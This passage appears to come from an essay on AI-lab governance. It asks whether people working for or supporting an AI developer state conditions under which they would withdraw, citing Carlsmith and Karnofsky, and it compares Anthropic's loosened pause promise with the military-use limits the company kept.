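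There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI developer's supporter publishing such conditions and later withdrawing because the developer broke them. Coxon gave up his equity but isn't known to have set out conditions in advance. Carlsmith has one fairly clear condition. If working at Anthropic kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks the time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but his post doesn't list what would make that the right choice, and a commenter asked about this. Karnofsky has said he wrote down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause, but this helps outsiders only if they can read what he wrote.

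The closest example is Anthropic's work as a supplier to the US military. Just after loosening its promise to pause, the company kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons under pressure from the Pentagon. The limits covered two specific uses, whereas the promise required Anthropic to judge how dangerous its own models were and whether its safeguards were ready. That difference may help explain why Anthropic kept the limits but loosened the promise, although a long pause could also have cost it far more than losing a military contract.
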